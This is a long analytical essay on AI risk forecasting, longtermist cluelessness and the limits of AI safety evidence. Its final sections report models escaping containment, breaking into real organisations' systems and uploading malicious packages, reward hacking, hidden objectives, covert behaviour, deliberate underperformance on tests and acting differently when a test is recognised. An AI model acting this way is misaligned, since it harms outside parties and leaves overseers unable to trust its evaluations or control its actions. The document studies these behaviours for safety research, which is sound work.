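The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk to justify restricting AI development. Their first concern is legitimacy, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. They see only three ways to justify a probability, and they think all three fail for AI.

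A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as car insurers do. But nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are too different to help. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

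A good track record could make a forecaster's judgement more credible, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it couldn't show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, though one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster got the better score.

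That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If all those questions were also about events that rare, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could run such a test on rare but ordinary events, such as dam failures. It could show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate, although a forecaster who is reliable on dams may still be wrong about AI.

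Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The way forecasts are scored may add to this bias. Under one popular rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance can never recover their score if it happens, but one who gives a 1% chance to a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

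Mistaken precautions can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 vaccinated. The decision may still have been reasonable given what officials knew, but several hundred people became seriously ill for no benefit.

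A mistaken restriction on AI could delay new medicines and slow the search for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a harmful policy is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify and which outside researchers can study most freely. Early rules can also go out of date. Some governments regulate models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training misses.

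Narayanan and Kapoor support government policies that would be useful across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Those policies probably include much of what Casper and colleagues propose, but not limits on AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The reply is right about the choice between acting and waiting. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of acting, and proof has a 70% chance of arriving in time, waiting makes sense only if *p* is below 0.33%. A government that waits is implicitly betting that *p* is that low.

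The point about legitimacy still holds despite this reply, because a government may have no right to impose even a good bet. But the point also applies to companies. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never accepted, and they could reasonably ask it for a justification too.

### How well forecasters have done

The best test of these arguments so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, and paid them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The participants included experts on the threats and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

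The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and the money on offer.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of acting now, and there is a 70% chance that proof would arrive in time, the worried group should act now and the sceptics should wait.

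By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
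| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from language models improving faster than people expected, so they amount to one mistake rather than four. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier case of the same error. In an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests that included MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

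Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did in the tournament with climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The real figure was about 10,000.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend.

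For existential risk, the most important result is that people's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how high they put the long-term risks. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a good short-run record gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%. But the results undercut their suggestion that governments, if they must listen to anyone, should listen to forecasting specialists over AI experts, because the specialists were no more accurate overall and were less accurate on AI progress.

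The surprises are weak evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, so they barely change *p*, but they are more relevant to *q*. If AI improves faster than people expect, there is less time to find proof and for governments to respond to it. When the loss is 1,000 times the cost, lowering the chance of timely proof from 70% to 30% cuts the *p* needed for action from 0.33% to 0.14%, which is only just above the sceptics' estimate.

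### Deciding in advance what would count

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. An if-then commitment records that agreement in advance. For example, a company might promise that if tests suggest a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with certain safeguards. Someone who thinks tests will never show this loses little by agreeing. Writing the trigger down early also makes it harder to explain the evidence away later, when the release is near and a lot of money depends on it.

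Bengio and colleagues report that twelve AI companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Several of these plans include if-then commitments.

Much depends on the wording of the trigger. If a company promises to act only once tests have proved a model dangerous, it faces the evidence dilemma again. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This standard requires much less evidence and will cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if the safeguards impose little burden.

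A commitment also fails if the warning sign never appears. In experiments, some models have performed worse on tests than they could have, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. Most of these commitments are also voluntary. The company chooses the trigger and decides whether a model has reached it, knowing that it could lose customers if it delays. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check such a decision before release.

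### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the autumn of 2026, for very different reasons. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The model gained limited internet access, and the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

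OpenAI now trains such models offline, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Its monitors automatically stop the training job if they detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which takes effect within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is an if-then rule with a clear trigger, and OpenAI can test it by simulating an escape and timing the response.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model than it had at the time. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

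An earlier Anthropic pause did follow incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues.

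But Amodei wanted the delay mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. The forecasters' estimate doesn't measure the gains in security or alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that two or three days of it would not, or it could achieve very little. Outside testers could partly answer this by trying to break in before and after the work.

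OpenAI learned from a failure small enough to recover from. Relying on such failures is reasonable only if the first serious one will also be small. Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on the first serious failure being small, but it is harder to know when the work is finished without an incident to fix. Publishing the required standard in advance would help, because outsiders could then judge whether the company had met it before training began.

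Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about the companies' earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on the pace of AI development. Among other measures, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept to this throughout.

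Lifland and his colleagues would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would postpone AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Neither side is waiting for proof of danger. Much of their disagreement is about *C*, the loss from acting, and whether an agreement with China could reduce it.

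## The view that effects on the far future cannot be known

Some critics accept that the far future matters enormously, but think it should have little influence on today's decisions because nobody can predict how those decisions will affect it. Nobody alive today will ever find out how their choices affected people ten thousand years from now, whereas a government that waits for proof that AI is dangerous may eventually get it.

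Tarsney (2022) quantifies this objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Forecasts usually get worse over longer periods, and it is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices over centuries. But the amount at stake also grows over longer periods, so the strength of the objection depends on whether the stakes grow faster than people's influence fades.

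### How later events cancel an effect

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives, counted by him as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is pandemic research that might prevent extinction. He considers only the good this research would do more than a thousand years from now.

Suppose the research determines whether humanity survives those thousand years. Later events could still cancel its effect. Humanity might survive and then die out anyway, or it might die out and be replaced by another intelligent species that evolves or arrives from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years.

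In the simpler version of the model, people never leave the solar system. Let *p* be the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the first thousand years, *v* the value of each later year of civilisation, and *r* the average number of cancelling events a year. The chance that no such event has happened after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Adding up the value over the *T* years that the solar system stays habitable gives:

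*p* × *v* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>) ÷ *r*

Tarsney chooses a very cautious *p*. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life, roughly today's level, and *T* at 500 million years.

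If a cancelling event happens once in 10,000 years on average, the research is worth 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 6 billion × 10,000, or 1.2 years of healthy life, while the supplements are worth 10,000 years. The research would match the supplements only if cancelling events happened about once in 83 million years.

In the second version, people start to settle other stars after the first thousand years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. If *w* is the yearly value of each settled star and *n*(*t*) is the number settled by year *t*, the research is worth:

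*p* × ∫ (*v* + *w* × *n*(*t*)) × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> *dt*

The sum runs from the end of the first thousand years until the last stars burn out. Settlers spread in every direction, so the number of stars they have settled grows with the cube of time. As a result, making cancelling events ten times rarer can make the research about 10,000 times more valuable.

| Average time between cancelling events | Research, Earth only (years of healthy life) | Research, with space settlement (years of healthy life) |
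|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

Assuming space settlement, the research beats the supplements if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, but far from obvious, that they are this rare.

Nobody knows how often cancelling events will happen, so a donor should consider several possibilities. Suppose the donor sees only a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events happen only once in a million years. That one-in-a-million combination alone makes the research worth 470,000 years of healthy life, 47 times as much as the supplements.

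But the money produces this benefit only if it also makes the difference between survival and extinction. The chance of both is about 2 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if donors simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views it depends on tiny probabilities and is therefore open to the charge of fanaticism.

Nobody has measured *p*, and a higher value would make the bet much less extreme. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that $1 million cuts the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 400 million. If a tenth of that were a lasting cut in extinction risk, *p* would be 12,500 times as high as Tarsney's. The research could then beat the supplements even if people never left Earth, provided cancelling events happened less often than about once every 6,700 years.

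### Why high risk can lower the value of safety

People who work on existential risk often think it is very high, perhaps 20% a century. If it stayed that high, a cancelling event would happen about once every 450 years, far too often for the research to beat the supplements in either version of Tarsney's model with his value of *p*.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this problem in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest calculation, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

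*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth this century plus everything after it, or *v* + *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which simplifies to *v* ÷ *r*. Multiplying the two gives the value of the project:

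*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

The starting level of risk cancels out when a project halves this century's risk. The project is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century. If the project instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it is worth less when the starting risk is higher, falling from half a century at 2% to a twentieth of a century at 20%.

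Shulman and Thornley's suite would remove about 5.4% of one decade's risk of global catastrophe. If we treat every such catastrophe as extinction, then under Thorstad's formula this reduction is worth 5.4% of a decade of life for 8 billion people, or 4.3 billion years of life. At $400 billion, the suite costs about $93 per year of life, compared with $100 for Tarsney's supplements. Counting every future generation would therefore make the suite about as cost-effective as a good health charity.

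Longtermists could reply that future centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad finds that this raises the value of reducing existential risk more for people who think the risk is low than for people who think it is high. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

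A better reply is that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, and each century of human life has the same value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20% forever. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 2.8 centuries.

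The time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low, is plausible if people learn to control dangerous technologies. Thorstad thinks the evidence for it is weak. Tarsney also calls it speculative, and points out that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but much less from AI or engineered pathogens. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today but still expects an enormous future needs to explain why the risk will fall and stay low.

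### Simple and complex cluelessness

These calculations assume that a project lowers the risk. Cluelessness is a deeper problem, because a clueless donor can't say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad in expectation.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, starts with the harmless case of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. The delay changes which people meet and which children they conceive. Those children change the world in turn, so the effects don't fade over time. They probably don't cancel out either, because the sum of many random effects tends to move further from zero as their number grows.

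Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her. We have no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other, so these possibilities shouldn't affect the decision. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Hilary Greaves's main example is donating to provide mosquito nets. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, although parents may have fewer children when more survive. Reasonable people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad overall. The donor can't assume that these arguments cancel out, because they are different arguments supported by different evidence.

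In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give an example with invented numbers. A donor can pay for mosquito nets, which do 10 units of good for a child, or grant a sick child's wish, which does 1. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but if the donor pays for the nets, population growth could make it anything from 30% to 80%.

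The wish is therefore worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6 units. The nets are worth between −60 and 15 units. A donor who can't narrow the range of probabilities can't tell which is better, even though the nets do ten times as much immediate good.

### What a trial of bed nets leaves open

A trial could show whether the immediate benefit of the nets is 10 units. But even if it turned out to be 50, the total would lie between −20 and 55, and the donor couldn't say whether the nets were better than the wish. The immediate benefit would have to exceed 76 units for the nets to be better at every probability in the range.

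In the first long critical reply under *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, the commenter raises this problem against Hilton's argument for short feedback loops. The commenter says that someone who accepts longtermist ethics can't avoid the problem by aiming at short-term improvements, because their projects will still have long-term effects, which will probably outweigh the short-term ones. The commenter sees no reason why evidence of short-term success would help predict whether those long-term effects are good, or how large they are.

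The objection seems right. A longtermist could accept everything GiveWell knows about mosquito nets and still not know whether the nets improve the world overall. For a longtermist, a trial helps only if the result it measures is a reasonable proxy for long-run value. Strong evidence about deaths in the next few years doesn't establish that link, so better evidence of this kind may not bring the two sides together.

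The commenter also thinks longtermists haven't taken complex cluelessness seriously enough in their own projects. Someone who rejects AI safety research because its distant effects are unknown can't then count the nets' distant effects as zero without a reason to treat the two differently.

Researchers could test some of the links. For example, another commenter suggested trials to test whether relieving poverty changes people's attitudes towards the long term. A good result would be useful, but it would not show how those attitudes affect the world over thousands of years.

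This is much less of a problem for someone who holds the present-people view. They need to know about side effects over the next few decades, such as crowding or changes in health services, and researchers have some chance of measuring those.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extends the problem in a series of essays on unawareness. People haven't thought of some possible outcomes, and they can describe others only vaguely. For example, "AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures, some much worse than others.

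In the third essay, DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who care equally about everyone affected cannot compare the overall consequences of their options. A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, people need to expect that an ideal reasoner who could weigh all the consequences would prefer it.
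2. If people's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no basis for expecting this.
3. Their understanding really is that vague, whichever two actions they compare.

If all three are true, we have no impartial reason to prefer mosquito nets to AI safety research, or to prefer either to doing nothing. People would still have other reasons to act, such as compassion and honesty.

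One response is that unknown effects cancel out, as they do when someone helps the old lady. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should change what people expect from the considerations they haven't yet discovered, so they can't assume an exact balance. Robi Rahman, a commenter, calls this good news because people could then improve their estimates in whatever direction the new information points. DiGiovanni answers that it points in several directions, with no clear way to combine them.

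Others argue that people's best guesses only need to be slightly better than chance, which good forecasters achieve on difficult political questions. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill extends to superintelligent AI or civilisations in space, because people understand these subjects much less and have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse their conclusions about them.

The third step is the hardest to accept because it seems to imply that nobody has an impartial reason to avoid starting a nuclear war. DiGiovanni answers such objections by saying that people can't directly perceive the total consequences of an action, so their confidence about the result isn't good evidence. That may be true, but to accept it, people must trust a long argument over one of their firmest judgements.

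In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges were not much persuaded and did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. But two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had co-written *Bracketing Cluelessness*, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is right.

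The winner, Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis with Shulman, argued that people can rule out some options even without precise probabilities. Suppose option X does 10 units of good on one view of the future and none on another, and option Y does the reverse. Option Z does 4 units on either view. Neither X nor Y beats Z on both views, but tossing a coin to choose between X and Y does, because it averages 5 units on each view.

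Clifton found this interesting but doubted that it helps much. An option can pass the test because it is best on one view and still be terrible on another. He gave the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company, which one reasonable view might recommend and another might strongly oppose.

### Extinction as a lasting state

Longtermists answer the worry that effects fade by pointing out that nobody can reverse extinction, and that a civilisation that survives could last a very long time. A good law, by contrast, can be repealed by later governments, or might have passed without a campaign. Tarsney thinks this difference is a reason for longtermists to prefer reducing extinction risk to reforming institutions or changing people's values.

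This reply assumes that no other civilisation would soon replace humanity. Tarsney thinks a replacement is unlikely to appear more than once in a million years, but published estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. The reply also assumes that later risks are low and that the future will contain more good than bad. If the risk instead stays high, as Thorstad thinks it may, preventing extinction this century adds only a few more centuries on average.

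It also has to be clear which actions make extinction less likely. Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that serious attempts to improve the distant future are especially likely to backfire. Kollin and colleagues report his examples: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and warnings about catastrophe could give dangerous people ideas.

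Suppose a project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to work. If the chance of success could be anything from 45% to 60%, a donor doesn't know whether the project helps. Knowing that extinction would last forever doesn't resolve that uncertainty, and it makes being wrong more serious.

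People can check for some kinds of backfire. Inspectors could count how many laboratories start handling a pathogen after a research programme publishes its results. It is much harder to find out whether a smaller arsenal has weakened deterrence, because the clearest test would be a crisis.

### Setting aside effects nobody can assess

Another reply, which Kollin and colleagues call bracketing, is to base the decision on the effects one can assess and leave out the rest. In their example, the donor doesn't know which option is better for future generations, so the donor sets those people aside. The nets are then better by 10 units to 1, and a trial of their immediate effect becomes useful again. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing generally favours neartermism, because effects on people in the near future are usually clearer.

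Bracketing assumes that the donor should leave some probabilities as a range. A donor willing to make a best guess could calculate an answer without setting anybody aside. For example, if they put the chance that resources run out with the nets at 40%, the nets would be worth nothing overall and they should pay for the wish. If they put it below 36%, they should choose the nets.

Bracketing also lets a small, clear benefit decide which action to take when much larger effects could be good or bad. This substantially changes the idea that only total consequences matter, and a committed longtermist may reject it because an effect doesn't become less important when nobody can estimate it.

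The donor must also choose which people to set aside. Suppose a policy will make either Ann or Ben 10 units better off and the other 9 units worse off, and nobody knows the odds. It will also make Carl half a unit worse off for certain. The policy does half a unit of good overall either way. But if the donor sets aside Ann and Ben because each could gain or lose, only Carl's loss remains and the donor rejects the policy. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest group for which the policy's overall effect is clear, which here is all three people.

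DiGiovanni, who co-wrote this version, doubts that even the best-justified forms of bracketing will tell people what to do in practice. He notes that mosquito nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so a donor may not be able to set the far future aside as a whole.

Friederich defends near-term work by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Helping the old lady leads to a particular child's birth only in combination with countless other details, whereas smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives. Effects that depend on so many details usually give no reason to prefer one action over the other. A donor to a net charity could then ignore which people are born and focus on effects that hold in many circumstances, such as a lasting change in population. Some of those effects may still be hard to judge, but researchers can study them.

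## How much technical AI safety research can learn in advance

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They get feedback much sooner than most people working on existential risk, because they can run an experiment on a model and often see the result the same day. But they can only experiment on current models, and the catastrophe they want to prevent would probably involve a much stronger one.

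### From an experiment to a lower risk

Four things have to happen before a new safety method reduces the risk of catastrophe. People can observe some of them now.

| Step | What people can observe now |
|---|---|
| The method works on a test | Nearly everything, within days or months |
| It works in the models people use today | Part of it, through incidents and records of use |
| It works in much stronger models | Only how it does in each new generation, once that exists |
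| Developers use it | Most of it, if they disclose what they do |

Suppose a funder thinks a method has an 80% chance of passing its tests, then a 60% chance of working in today's models, then a 30% chance of working in much stronger ones, and then a 50% chance of being used by developers. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 7%. If the method passes its tests and works in today's models, the chance rises to 15%. If it fails its tests, the chance drops to roughly zero. Experiments are therefore better at ruling out bad methods than at establishing good ones.

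The 30% is the hardest number to check. If it could be anything from 3% to 60%, the original 7% could be anything from 0.7% to 14%. Experiments on today's models narrow that range only if stronger models will resemble them.

Guesses like these are a large part of why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell's cost per life saved. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published such figures. Michael Dickens commented that rough estimates are possible, but they require making up some of the inputs, and different inputs would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

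Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes too quickly for long studies. She recalled that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT was less than three years old when she wrote that. By the time an eight-year trial of a safety method was published, the models it tested would no longer be in use.

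### Looking for a hidden objective

A safety test is easier to interpret when somebody already knows the right answer. In a study Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. The researchers invented 52 quirks for reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during its training. One quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to seek high scores by exploiting these quirks, and not to admit it.

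Four teams had three days to investigate the model. The three that could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, all found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

People can evidently find a hidden objective under good conditions, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The researchers also created the objective on purpose, using documents that the successful teams could search. An objective that arose by accident might leave fewer traces.

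A newer tool may help investigators who cannot see the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of a model to translate the model's internal activity into English. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately.

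The tool's descriptions aren't guaranteed to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with the tool investigated the model better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data. A tool whose descriptions were only plausible would probably have failed this test.

Researchers can also create a problem deliberately to learn what causes it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on 80 real training environments where reward hacking was possible.

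The researchers then put the model in a simulation based on an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The model attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%. Eight ordinary Claude models, including the version of Claude Opus the researchers had started from, never attacked it.

The extra training is therefore the likely cause, but the model received an extreme amount of it. When Anthropic reviewed its normal training environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged a little over 10% of them, and some of those were merely broken. The experiment shows that cheating in training can make a model willing to attack other systems, but not how much such cheating contributed to any real attack.

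### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert behaviour. They defined this as a model deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against it and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

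Covert behaviour fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained.

The trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. A model that detects a test may not act as it would in ordinary use, which makes any test weaker evidence. Suppose a model behaves covertly in 13% of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test. If it detects nine tests in ten, the tests will show a rate of only 1.3%, even though the rate in ordinary use is still 13%.

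Recognising the tests probably doesn't explain all of o3's fall from 13% to 0.4%. For that to be the only cause, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests after training. But nobody can say how much of the fall recognition does explain. Counting the times a model mentions being tested isn't enough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects more realistic tests to help for a while, until models learn to recognise those too.

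### Four break-ins

Anthropic got unplanned feedback in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, along with a much longer assessment.

All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its target's.

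In one of the other two cases, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the exercise kept it running, and it broke into someone else's machine. In the last case, an unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

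Anthropic's pre-release tests for bad behaviour had not revealed anything this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Once researchers knew about that combination, they could build a simulation of it within weeks. They counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. The table also shows two related tests.

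| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the rebuilt exercise | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Biased reasoning, average score (1 is best, 10 is worst) | about 4.6 | about 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It can mislead as a proxy for the danger, even though it seems a natural one. Judged by it, Mythos 5 would have seemed slightly safer than Opus 4.8, which was only half as likely to do severe harm. The two newest models did better on all three measures. The rates are probably too high, because the automated system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

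Recognising a simulation seems to have made behaviour worse in this exercise. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm, its written reasoning correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. In the Apollo Research study, recognising a test was associated with better behaviour. Researchers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that a model always behaves worse in real life than in tests.

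### What Anthropic learned from them

At first Anthropic thought the break-ins were mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic considered that view too generous and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts.

Its conclusion changed partly because of experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the original record, altered the evidence it had, and observed what it did next. Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record that showed the company was a real business barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

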